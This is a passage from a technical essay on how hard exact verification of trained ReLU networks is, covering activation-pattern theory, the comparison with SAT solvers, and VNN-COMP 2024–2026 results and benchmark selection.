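The theorem does refute one explanation of the hardness, that hard networks depend on exact coincidences between weights, which any disturbance would destroy. Its noise level is also conservative. In small examples that Soltanalian solved exactly, noise about 86 times as strong still preserved 99% of the answers for networks of 128 blocks.

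But a robust region of weights can still be very hard to find. With 64 clauses, the network has up to 900 weights and biases. Even if each only had to land within a given tenth of its range, a random draw of all 900 would succeed with a probability of 10⁻⁹⁰⁰. Gradient descent doesn't draw weights at random, though, and some hard networks may look nothing like a 3-SAT formula. So the theorem isn't evidence that training produces networks that are hard to verify, but it does mean that the messiness of trained weights is no reason to expect easy ones.

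Wurm contrasts this with a guarantee that must hold for every setting of the weights within some range, as an engineer might want for a chip whose memory can develop faults. That problem is probably harder than anything in NP, even for networks without ReLUs.

### How many activation patterns networks have

The favourable evidence from theory concerns activation patterns. An activation pattern records which neurons are active for a given input. N neurons allow 2ᴺ patterns on paper, but a verifier only has to deal with those that some allowed input produces. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that a network with random weights has, on average, at most

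(T·N)ᵈ / d!

patterns per unit of input volume. Here d is the number of inputs, N is at least d, and T is a constant that depends on the network's gradients and biases.

As the input to a one-input network varies, the activation pattern changes wherever a neuron's weighted input crosses zero. Crossing zero many times takes either very large gradients or finely coordinated ones. A typical neuron crosses only a few times, so the number of patterns grows roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, N. This bound does not depend on depth, whereas the largest possible number of patterns grows exponentially with depth.

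For trained networks the support is experimental, because the theory doesn't guarantee that T stays bounded during training. Hanin and Rolnick counted patterns on planes through the input space of MNIST networks. The count started near N²/2 and changed little over 20 epochs of training. They also tried to raise the count by training a 96-neuron network to memorise random labels for random points in the plane. The formula predicts 96²/2 = 4,608 patterns, and training never raised the number by more than a small constant factor.

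This matters a great deal for verification when there are few inputs. A verifier can list the patterns by adding neurons one at a time and checking which regions each one cuts, then solve one linear program per region. For an ACAS Xu network with 300 neurons and five inputs, the rule of thumb Nᵈ/d! gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ patterns, compared with 2 × 10⁹⁰ if every on/off combination of neurons could occur. In typical networks, the number of patterns thus seems to grow exponentially with the number of inputs but not with depth.

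For images the bound is nearly useless. Hanin and Rolnick's bound is 2ᴺ, the number of conceivable patterns, when a network has fewer neurons than inputs, and an MNIST image has 784 inputs. For a network with 10,000 neurons and the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image, the rule of thumb still allows about 10²⁹⁰⁷ of the 10³⁰¹⁰ conceivable patterns. The experiments counted patterns on lines and planes, so they don't show how many the full space contains.

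The number of activation patterns also doesn't distinguish hard networks from easy ones. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron switches along a flat boundary, and randomly placed boundaries produce the largest possible number of regions, each with its own pattern. Before the noise is added, Soltanalian's hard network has fewer regions than a random network of the same size, because all the literal neurons for one variable switch at the same place, x = ½. So having few patterns for its size cannot be the benign structure that the argument depends on.

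Local robustness depends more on what happens close to a given input. Hanin and Rolnick's earlier *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) examined the distance from an input to the nearest point where some neuron switches. According to the summary in *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023), this distance in a random network is about a constant divided by the number of neurons. On MNIST, it stayed roughly the same throughout training. So in a larger network, a smaller change to the input is enough to switch a neuron. This is some evidence that robustness within a fixed distance gets harder to verify as networks grow.

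Later work is more encouraging. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, describe experiments by Humayun and colleagues in which the number of linear regions near the training data fell sharply late in training, while robustness to adversarial inputs rose. They ran similar experiments and proved that networks which represent their data in few dimensions have a lower density of region boundaries around the data. Fewer boundaries near an input should mean fewer unstable neurons, so this structure could plausibly make verification easier. But the findings cover only inputs near the data, and the theorems concern robustness and the ranks of weight matrices, not solving time.

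### The comparison with SAT solvers

Katz and colleagues compared their verifier to solvers for logic puzzles, called SAT solvers. A modern SAT solver guesses the value of a variable, works out the consequences and, when it reaches a contradiction, adds a constraint that rules out the guesses responsible. Li, Chung and colleagues (2021) report in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas* that such solvers easily handle industrial formulas with tens of millions of variables, although the problem is NP-complete. Most of these formulas come from checking hardware and software. Worst-case hardness may matter as little for trained networks as it does for these formulas.

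But the same solvers fail on much smaller formulas. Mosca and Verschoor (2019), in *Factoring semi-primes with (quantum) SAT-solvers*, wrote the multiplication of two unknown primes as a formula and fixed the product, so that any solution gives the factors. For a product of n bits, the formula has about 0.75n² variables. The running time of a leading 2016 solver grew exponentially with n. RSA-100, a 330-bit number from a public factoring challenge, was too large for it to factor, although the formula has only about 82,000 variables. Methods designed for factoring took only days to factor the same number in 1991.

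The multiplication circuit performs ordinary schoolbook multiplication and wasn't designed to defeat a solver. The difficulty comes from asking which inputs produce a given output, and a verifier's question has the same form. (SAT ReLU, a competition benchmark, instead builds its networks from logic formulas.) Still, Mosca and Verschoor also note that hard formulas are surprisingly difficult to generate, which fits the optimistic view.

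Researchers have long looked for the property that makes industrial formulas easy. Li and colleagues divide the candidates into rigorous ones, which lead to provable time limits, and correlative ones, which track the solving times that people measure. In 2021 they knew of none that was strongly both:

- *Treewidth* measures how far a formula's network of shared variables is from a tree. Small treewidth guarantees fast solving, but many industrial formulas have large treewidth and are easy anyway.
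- A *backdoor* is a set of variables whose values, once fixed, make the rest of the formula easy. Industrial formulas often have large backdoors, and the size is only weakly related to solving time.
- *Community structure* means that the variables form clusters with few links between them. *Community Structure in Industrial SAT Instances* (2016) found it to be strong in industrial formulas and very weak in random ones. But *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016) proved that the problem remains NP-hard for formulas that have it.

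A newer candidate is the proofdoor. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, cut a formula into a sequence of chunks. Between one chunk and the next they place a summary, a set of clauses that carries forward everything the later chunks need. They proved that an unsatisfiable formula with n variables then has a proof whose length is of the order of

n · 3^(w+s) · k · c,

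where k is the number of chunks, c is the largest number of clauses in a summary, w measures how tangled a chunk is, and s is the number of earlier summary clauses that each new one relies on. If w and s grow only like the logarithm of n, and k and c no faster than n, the length is polynomial. An idealised solver that always makes the right guesses also finds the proof in polynomial time. Real solvers have no such luck, and deciding whether a formula has a proofdoor of a given quality is itself NP-hard.

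Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, tested the idea on 766 families of formulas from hardware verification. The formulas in each family describe the same design over 1 to 100 time steps. Solving time grew linearly in 333 families, faster but still polynomially in 268, and exponentially in 148, and the growth was unclear in 17. Treewidth and community structure did not separate the linear families from the exponential ones, but proofdoor size mostly did. The solver built up small proofdoors in the linear families, while the proofdoors the researchers sampled in the exponential families grew exponentially.

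About a fifth of these families, all from an established hardware benchmark, showed exponential growth. Industrial problems can therefore be hard, even in a field known for its success. Likewise, a verifier that does well on some kinds of trained networks may not do well on the next.

The comparison is also weakened by Li and colleagues' explanation for the structure of industrial formulas, which is that people design the underlying systems in modules and hierarchies. Nobody lays out a trained network this way. Gradient descent may produce some other structure that is just as useful to a verifier, but that would need separate evidence.

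### What a favourable theorem would have to state

One could support the argument from benign training by proving that, for certain kinds of data and specifications, gradient descent from random starting weights produces, with probability at least 1 − δ, a network on which a given complete verifier finishes in time polynomial in the network's size and 1/δ.

Size would have to include the number of inputs and layers, since Froese and colleagues show that both are sources of hardness. The theorem would also have to limit the data. If gradient descent produced a network that multiplies binary numbers exactly, we could add the neurons that Sälzer and Lange use to force inputs to be 0 or 1. Checking whether the network can output a given product would then be a factoring problem. Proving the theorem for all data would therefore require proving either that gradient descent never learns such a function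 or that factoring is easy. The theorem would have to limit the specifications too, because difficulty depends on the robustness distance as well as on the network.

One way to prove such a theorem would be to show that a trained network with N neurons has at most log₂ N unstable ones, which would limit a verifier to N cases. Another would be to show that training makes the margin larger than the relaxation error, so the verifier would not have to split into cases.

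Soltanalian, Froese and colleagues, and Wurm each reviewed related work in 2026, and none mentions a theorem that guarantees fast exact verification for networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. The closest results fall well short of one. Hanin and Rolnick believed that the relevant constant stays bounded throughout training in extremely wide networks, but they had not checked all the details, and the resulting bound on the number of patterns would still have the number of inputs in its exponent. Patel and Montúfar call a theory of how linear regions change during training a major open challenge, even for shallow networks.

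## Results of the verification competitions

Without a theorem, the argument from benign training depends on its third premise, that complete verifiers already succeed on trained networks. Most of the public evidence for that premise comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020.

### How VNN-COMP works

Each spring, researchers and companies propose benchmarks, which are sets of related instances. The teams that enter tools then vote, and a benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of them want it. In 2026, the proposers included Collins Aerospace, several university groups and many of the competing teams. Ladner and colleagues report that the regular track that year had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and that 13 tools took part.

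Each benchmark's proposer sets its time limits. Tools had 116 seconds for each ACAS Xu instance, 100 seconds for each CIFAR-100 image and up to 480 seconds for each traffic sign. The organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and most teams choose one with a single graphics card and 24 GB of graphics memory. An "undecided" result therefore usually means that the tool found no answer within a few minutes on modest hardware. However, the teams know the benchmarks beforehand and may tune their tools to each one, which an ordinary user would struggle to do as well.

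For the ranking, the best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points and the others get a proportional share. The score therefore doesn't measure how much of a benchmark a tool solved. For example, α,β-CROWN got 100 points on the traffic sign benchmark without proving any specification. The counts of decided instances are more informative.

A wrong answer loses as many points as 15 correct answers gain, so guessing raises a tool's score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses are right. NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, scored zero on one 2026 benchmark after giving 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones.

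But the organisers can only penalise the errors they detect, and for most instances nobody knows the right answer in advance. The organisers can check counterexamples but not proofs, so a false proof goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Eventually they want to require proofs that a separate program can check.

According to Kaulen and colleagues, in 2025 the tool NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, while α,β-CROWN reported counterexamples for 29, so at least 19 instances received both a proof and a counterexample. When the organisers required counterexamples to reproduce exactly on their own machine, NNV lost no points and won the benchmark. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth for rounding, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong and its score fell to zero.

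Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample that misses the output condition by at most 0.0001 still earns points but no longer counts against a tool that claims a proof. The results can therefore contain contradictions. One cruise-control benchmark in the extended track, which is for less popular proposals, had 50 instances. α,β-CROWN got credit for 34 proofs and another tool for 17 counterexamples, so at least one instance was credited both ways.

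### What the tools solved in 2026

α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It also gave one wrong answer. Nearly a third of all instances come from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers, which it solved completely. Without that benchmark its share falls to 91%.

Thirteen of the 24 benchmarks are fully solved. Most of these have few inputs, or specifications that let only a few inputs vary. One of them, cersyve, consists of controllers with two to six inputs, and its specifications cover every state within fixed bounds instead of a small region around a data point. α,β-CROWN proved six of the 12 instances and refuted the other six. These results fit the theory that having few inputs limits the number of activation patterns, and they are good evidence that the benign-training argument holds for small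 controllers.

The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on the benchmarks that matter most here.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Instances | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

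Verifiers have improved most on ACAS Xu. The first ones took from seconds to days per instance, and some runs never finished. In 2026 three tools decided all 186 instances within the 116-second limit, and α,β-CROWN typically took about two seconds per proof. The networks haven't changed, so the improvement comes from better algorithms and hardware. A slow verifier is therefore poor evidence that an instance is hard, since better methods later solved some of the instances that defeated the early tools.

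The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks classify small photographs into 100 and 200 classes, respectively. They are ResNets, a common design for image classifiers, and the larger CIFAR-100 network is almost identical to the standard ResNet-18. With 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN decided 80% of the CIFAR-100 instances and 88.5% of the TinyImageNet instances. Another tool decided one more TinyImageNet instance, for a total of 89%.

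The traffic-sign networks are binarized, meaning most of their weights are restricted to −1 and 1 so that they can run on cheap hardware. Each specification allows the pixels of one image to change by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15 units. No tool proved any of these specifications, but *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for all 45 instances that year. If these networks are hardly ever robust at the tested distances, there may be nothing to prove, and the benchmark provides little evidence about how hard proofs would be. α,β-CROWN refuted 43 instances in 2025 and 36 in 2026, and none of the competition reports explains the decline.

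### How far simple methods get

The results of SuperSimple, a 2026 entrant written by Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University, indicate how much of the competition is easy. The program runs a gradient attack, then tries to prove the specification with CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops if these fail. It decided 1,551 instances, or 46%, without splitting any problem into cases.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, 27% as many. An ordinary attack can therefore find most of the counterexamples in the competition, but most of the proofs require more than one pass of bound computation.

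The 46% probably understates how many instances are easy. SuperSimple has no results for a benchmark of engine-lifetime predictors that seven other tools solved completely, which suggests a problem with how it handled the files. It decided 149 of 150 instances on a malware benchmark, so that benchmark hardly distinguishes a sophisticated verifier from a simple one. It decided only half of the ACAS Xu instances. Those networks are small and fully solved, but they aren't trivial, because many of the proofs need branch and bound.

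Kaulen offers SuperSimple partly as a way to identify benchmarks that have become too easy. It also helps judge the benign-training argument. If trained networks had structure that made the relaxation nearly exact, SuperSimple would prove nearly as many instances as the full verifier, but it does not on these benchmarks. Part of that gap is artificial, though, because some proposers deliberately removed instances that CROWN could prove.

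### Vibecheck

The runner-up, Vibecheck, decided 3,108 instances and made no detected errors. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines known techniques, including bound propagation, α-CROWN-style slopes and mixed integer programming, with a branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors that Wehbe and Bak call "maybe new".

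Writing a competitive verifier no longer takes years of work by a specialised team. But Vibecheck could not do much more than the existing tools. On the CORA benchmark, for instance, it proved 25 instances, refuted 127 and left 28 undecided, the same counts as α,β-CROWN. It also came within two instances of α,β-CROWN on CIFAR-100 and within one on TinyImageNet.

The two programs were written separately but stop at nearly the same point, which suggests that the remaining difficulty doesn't come from bugs or poor engineering in either of them. Both rely on linear bounds and branch and bound, however, so they may share a weakness. Their agreement is therefore evidence that these instances are hard for current methods, but only weak evidence that they would be hard for every method.

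### Where the undecided instances are

α,β-CROWN failed on 209 instances, counting its one wrong answer. They are concentrated in a few benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Instances without a correct answer | Share of that benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| ViT (small vision transformers) | 77 | 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 40 | 20% |
| CORA | 28 | 16% |
| TinyImageNet | 23 | 12% |
| Challenging Certified Training | 22 | 37% |
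| Six others | 19 | – |

The six others are the traffic signs (9), the object detector YOLO (6) and four benchmarks with one instance each.

Of the 209 instances, 207 involve networks trained to classify, detect or generate images. By contrast, α,β-CROWN solved all 100 instances of SAT ReLU, whose networks were built to encode logic formulas. So for current verifiers at these time limits, hard instances are not limited to artificial constructions.

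However, few of the 207 come from networks with plain training. The ViT networks were trained mainly on attacked images, and the CIFAR-100 networks were trained using CROWN's bounds. The Challenging Certified Training networks were also trained with methods of this kind. Such training usually aims to make networks more robust or easier to verify, so it should reduce the number of undecided instances. A timeout after 100 seconds also doesn't show that the solving time grows exponentially, since some of these instances might need only ten minutes.

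ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 ViT instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Without an independent check, ACT's result is weak evidence that those instances are easy. The benchmark's proposers had already removed the instances for which a strong attack found a counterexample, so a false proof would be hard to detect. The organisers also counted ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as wrong, and it decided only a quarter of the CIFAR-100 instances.

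### Better tools or easier tasks

The overall success rate is a poor measure of progress because the benchmarks change every year. α,β-CROWN decided 95.7% of the regular track in 2024, 95.4% in 2025 and 93.8% in 2026, while the track grew from 12 benchmarks to 24. On the benchmarks added since 2024, it decided 88% in 2026.

Twelve benchmarks were in the regular track in all three years, although the proposers of one, an image generator called cGAN, renewed it in 2026. The table gives the number of instances that α,β-CROWN decided.

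| Benchmark | Instances | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 149 | 129 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 174 | 175 | 177 |
| CORA | 180 | 158 | 153 | 152 |
| The nine others | 1,807 | 1,804 | 1,806 | 1,805 |
| Total | 2,387 | 2,285 | 2,263 | 2,294 |

By 2024, α,β-CROWN could decide almost every instance in nine of the twelve benchmarks. Nearly all the instances it failed to decide in any of the three years were in the other three benchmarks, which consist of image classifiers, and progress on those benchmarks was slow.

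The instances in a benchmark can also change from year to year. On the engine-lifetime benchmark, α,β-CROWN decided all 62 instances every year, but the number of counterexamples fell from 32 to 23 to 17, so the organisers must have used new instances. If the 200 CIFAR-100 images are also a fresh random sample each year, chance would typically move the count by about six up or down. The rise from 149 in 2024 to 160 in 2026 could then be due to chance. The dip to 129 in 2025 is harder to attribute to chance, and the competition reports don't explain it.

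The gains are clearer elsewhere. On ViT, α,β-CROWN decided 84 instances in 2024, 125 in 2025 and 123 in 2026, too large a change to be luck. Other tools have also caught up. PyRAT decided 1,760 of the instances in the twelve shared benchmarks in 2024, 1,886 in 2025 and 2,118 in 2026. Some of the 2026 increase may come from hardware, because PyRAT's team switched to a machine with a graphics card that year.

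The tasks became somewhat harder, while the best tool scored as well as before and the other tools improved, so easier tasks do not explain the high scores of recent years. To measure progress properly, the organisers would need to keep a fixed set of instances. All three competition reports list benchmarks for tracking progress among their ideas for the future.

### How proposers choose the instances

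Proposers choose the instances instead of drawing them at random from trained networks. Some of their choices raise the success rate and others lower it, so a rate of 94% is not an estimate for trained networks in general.

Proposers often make the instances easier by shrinking the network, because at least one tool must be able to load the benchmark and have some chance of solving it. The YOLO benchmark replaces the main part of a well-known object detector with a much smaller network. The ViT benchmark uses transformers with two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters. For NN4Sys, a benchmark of networks used inside databases and video streaming, the proposers replaced a tree of several networks with a single one because verifiers couldn't handle the switch between them.

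Proposers also choose small sets of allowed inputs. MetaRoom tests whether a classifier for indoor scenes still recognises an object when the camera moves. α,β-CROWN decided 99 of its 100 instances, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. A proof for such a movement is valid, but it guarantees almost nothing about how the classifier will perform on a robot that drives through a room.

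Other choices make the instances harder. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could already verify, and include only a small proportion with known counterexamples. SuperSimple therefore proved nothing on either benchmark. The success rate on all test images would be higher than the published one. For example, if the filter removed half of the images, a success rate of 80% on the rest would mean 90% overall.

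Challenging Certified Training shows how large this effect can be. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 instances before choosing the 60, and only 5% timed out. In the competition, which also had shorter time limits, 37% were undecided.

The winning team, α,β-CROWN, proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, and those seven account for 147 of the 209 instances it failed on. Developers who want to improve a tool have a reason to collect problems it can't yet solve.

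The net effect of these two kinds of selection can't be calculated, because filtering mostly affects which images proposers choose for a given network, while shrinking affects which networks and specifications appear at all. Correcting for the filtering would raise the success rate on small image classifiers but provide no evidence about large networks or wide sets of inputs.

### Why VGG16 is weaker evidence than its size suggests

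Proposers generally use small networks, but VGG16 seems to be an exception. This well-known image classifier has 138 million parameters, dozens of times as many as the CIFAR-100 networks. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 VGG16 instances in 2026. It also decided all 18 in 2024 and 2025, finding a counterexample for one of them in 2025.

However, the number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. About 124 million of VGG16's parameters are in its last three layers, which have fewer than 10,000 neurons. A verifier has to process those parameters when it computes bounds, but the number of cases depends on the unstable neurons, and therefore on the specification.

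Ladner and colleagues describe specifications in this benchmark that range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, which are the three colour values of each pixel in a 224 × 224 image. They don't report how many values may change in each instance, or how large the changes may be. We therefore can't assume that all 18 proofs cover changes to all 150,528 values.

When only one pixel can change, the verification problem is far smaller than the network. Each neuron in VGG16's first layer takes input from a patch of 3 × 3 pixels. One pixel belongs to at most nine patches, and the layer has 64 neurons for each patch, so the change reaches at most 576 of the layer's about 3.2 million neurons. The layer's other neurons receive a fixed input and can't be unstable. The change spreads to more neurons in later layers, but only three input values vary, which also limits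 the number of activation patterns.

Specifications that let every pixel change can also be easy, if the permitted change is tiny and nearly all neurons stay stable. The results of weaker tools suggest that many of the instances are easy in one of these two ways. In 2024, nnenum proved 13 of the 18 without a graphics card. The time limits were also generous, averaging 20 minutes per instance, compared with 100 seconds for CIFAR-100.

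The VGG16 results show that a verifier can load a network of this size, compute valid bounds through all its layers and finish some proofs. To learn how difficulty grows with size, researchers would have to verify progressively larger networks while keeping constant the number of inputs that vary and how much those inputs may change.

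## Measured solving times for networks trained in different ways

The competition benchmarks differ in architecture, data and specifications as well as in training, so researchers can't use them to isolate the effect of training. They have to keep the architecture fixed and change only how the network gets its weights. An untrained network keeps its random starting weights. Standard training lowers the error on the original examples. Adversarial training lowers the error on examples that a gradient attack has altered, which makes the network more robust but isn't designed to make robustness easier to prove. Certified training adds a term to the loss that rewards tight verifier bounds.

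If gradient descent itself produced benign structure, standard training should make a network much easier to verify, and the added term should have little effect.

### How weights make neurons unstable

For neurons in the first layer, there is an exact condition for instability. Suppose a neuron receives z for the original image, and every pixel can move up or down by ε. Its input then ranges from z − ε‖w‖₁ to z + ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The neuron is unstable exactly when

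|z| < ε‖w‖₁.

A larger radius ε or many large weights therefore make more neurons unstable. With 784 inputs and an average absolute weight of 0.05, ‖w‖₁ is about 39. At a radius of 0.02, the neuron is unstable whenever z lies between −0.78 and 0.78. If training reduced half of those weights to zero, this range would halve.

The condition also roughly estimates how many neurons are unstable before training. With random starting weights and a typical MNIST digit, about 80% of first-layer neurons are unstable at a radius of 0.02, and nearly all are at 0.1. The overall scale of the weights doesn't matter, because it multiplies both sides of the inequality by the same factor. So untrained networks aren't easy to verify by this measure, and the standard training loss has no term that directly rewards stable neurons.

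### Early comparisons

*Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) describes an early form of certified training, in which a second network learns to supply the verifier's bounds. The resulting classifiers were very easy to verify. In 15 milliseconds per test image, the verifier proved an upper bound on the error rate that was close to the error rate a strong attack achieved, so a slower verifier could have lowered the bound only slightly.

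Adversarial training gave much worse results. The researchers got no useful bounds for convolutional networks trained this way, so they switched to smaller, fully connected networks with a penalty on ‖w‖₁. Even these had weaker bounds than the certified networks at every time limit. Because this verifier was incomplete, the comparison shows that quick proofs were missing but doesn't show that a complete verifier would have failed.

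*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2019) was the first paper to determine the exact robustness of an MNIST classifier at a radius of 0.1. Its complete verifier found counterexamples for 4.38% of the test images and proved that the others had none. The classifier was produced by certified training, and a network with the same architecture but adversarial training took many times longer to verify. Solving time depended more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number of neurons.

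Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2019) then made stability a training goal in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*. For each neuron with bounds l and u, they added the term

−tanh(1 + l·u)

to the loss. For a stable neuron, the product l·u is positive and the term is close to its minimum of −1. For an unstable one, the product is negative and the term rises. Encouraging zero weights had already brought some previously intractable problems within reach, and the stability term made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

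*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) later pursued the same aim. Its training method favors neurons that stay in the same state when the input changes slightly. This gave a larger share of stable neurons, more proofs and generally shorter solving times than other training methods. The paper also reports that adversarial training made networks more robust, but that these networks became harder to verify as the radius grew.

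### One architecture, three training methods

The CORA benchmark comes closest to the comparison that the argument from benign training needs. Its nine networks each have seven hidden layers of 250 neurons. For each of three data sets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers), one network had standard training and two had certified training. One certified method uses interval bounds, and the other uses more flexible shapes to enclose the possible outputs. Tools had about 30 seconds per instance.

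Ladner and colleagues don't label the individual results by training method. But the first 60 results follow a pattern that repeats every three instances, as if the three networks for one data set took turns on the same 20 images. The benchmark has 60 specifications for its 180 instances, which fits this reading. α,β-CROWN's results for these 60 instances were:

| Position in each group of three | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
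|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 18 | 2 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 19 |
| Third | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The proofs took about one second each and the refutations about 0.3 seconds. On the second network, no tool decided more than one of the 20 instances. All three networks have the same architecture and were trained by gradient descent, so neither the architecture nor gradient descent can explain why one network was so easy to verify and another so hard. The training objective is the most likely cause, although the results don't show which objective was used to train each network.

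The differences between the methods are less clear on the other two data sets. α,β-CROWN refuted all of the next 60 instances within a fraction of a second, so none of them could be proved. Of the last 60, it proved five, refuted 48 and left seven undecided.

*Veriphi* (Deshmukh, Savin and Arya, 2026) also compared standard, adversarial and certified training. On MNIST, training with interval bounds gave a certified accuracy of 78%, meaning that the network classified 78% of the images correctly and was provably robust on them. On CIFAR-10, the same approach certified almost nothing, while adversarial training reached a certification rate of 94% at small radii. Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that the best training method depends on the data set.

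Other networks trained with interval bounds do far better on CIFAR-10, so the failure on that dataset can't be a general property of the bounds. The failure does show that adding a verification term doesn't guarantee success. If the term is too strong, the network may stop learning the task. The good result for adversarial training applies only to small radii, where most neurons are stable anyway.

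### Kaulen's 60,000 queries

The largest of these measurements covers certified training alone. Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP, a method whose loss combines the error on attacked images with a penalty based on interval bounds. For each network, Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues published the results, which also allow the calculation in the last column:

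| Data set and radius | Network | Accuracy | Proved robust | Timeouts | Timeouts per correctly classified image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 (6.58%) | 7.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 (14.33%) | 16.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 (1.34%) | 2.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 (1.32%) | 2.3% |
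| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 (2.36%) | 5.7% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 (4.01%) | 9.6% |

Of the 60,000 queries, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out. This rate understates the difficulty because it includes images that the network misclassifies even without any change. Such an image is its own counterexample, so its query is trivial. About 8% of the queries on correctly classified images timed out.

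Widening the network more than doubled the number of timeouts on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, raised it by 70% on TinyImageNet, and made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. So width alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. There were also only two widths in each case, which is too few to tell whether difficulty grows polynomially or exponentially with width.

The larger radius had fewer timeouts. This doesn't necessarily contradict the condition for unstable neurons, because each network was trained for its own radius, so the table doesn't show the effect of increasing the radius on a fixed network. Developers usually give the interval penalty more weight at large radii, which would make more neurons stable. There were also more quick refutations at the larger radius. At 8/255, α,β-CROWN refuted about 36% of the images that the smaller network classified correctly,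 compared with 13% at 2/255. Training for the larger radius reduced accuracy from about 84% to 57%.

So many runs timed out that it is still unknown which of the two CIFAR-10 networks is more robust at 2/255, even after 20,000 runs of a leading verifier. The verifier proved more images robust for the smaller network, but any image that timed out may be robust too. The true share of robust images lies between 66.0% and 72.6% for the smaller network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one.

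### The 60 instances in the competition

Kaulen drew the Challenging Certified Training benchmark from these queries. A simple random sample of 60 would have contained about three timeouts and many trivial cases. Kaulen therefore used stratified sampling, which divides the queries into categories and draws a fixed number from each. For every network, the benchmark contains:

- two instances that had taken up to 10 seconds
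- two that had taken 10 to 100 seconds
- three that had taken 100 to 1,000 seconds
- three that had timed out.

Timeouts thus make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original queries. The benchmark also weights the networks differently. It includes three of the 1,433 timeouts for the wide CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 and three of the 132 for the one at 8/255. α,β-CROWN, the best tool on this benchmark, decided 38 of the 60 instances, proving 27 and finding counterexamples for 11.

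Ladner and colleagues list ten instances per network, apparently in the order of the four categories, judging by the solving times. If so, α,β-CROWN decided 36 of the 42 instances that it had solved in Kaulen's original runs, and two of the 18 that had timed out. The six previously solved instances that it failed to decide were all from the category of 100 to 1,000 seconds, and the time limit in the competition averaged only six minutes.

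Vibecheck also decided those two former timeouts, plus a third, by finding a counterexample to each in less than nine seconds. The original runs had each spent 1,000 seconds on a false claim, and a better attack would have ended them almost at once. No tool proved any of the other 15.

Another tool can also be much faster at proofs. NeuralSAT proved three instances on the wide TinyImageNet network in about 14 seconds each, assuming the networks are listed in the same order as in Kaulen's table. α,β-CROWN took almost 70 seconds on each in the competition and more than 100 in the original runs. Solving time therefore depends on the verifier as well as the network and the specification.

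### Why averages hide the hard cases

In the tests of β-CROWN on CIFAR-10, three of the 100 specifications took most of the solving time. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if very large values are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

Branch and bound can easily produce a heavy tail. Suppose each additional level of splitting doubles the solving time, and only half as many images need each further level. Half of the images then take one second, a quarter take two seconds, an eighth take four, and so on. Each group adds half a second to the average:

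½·1 + ¼·2 + ⅛·4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

The verifier decides half the images within a second. However, the average solving time grows without bound as the time limit rises, because doubling the limit only halves the number of undecided images.

The average solving time in such data depends heavily on the time limit. In Kaulen's measurement, timeouts alone add about 50 seconds to the average time per query, because 4.99% of the queries reached the 1,000-second limit. With a limit of 10,000 seconds, they could add as much as 500 seconds, even though the networks would be no harder to verify.

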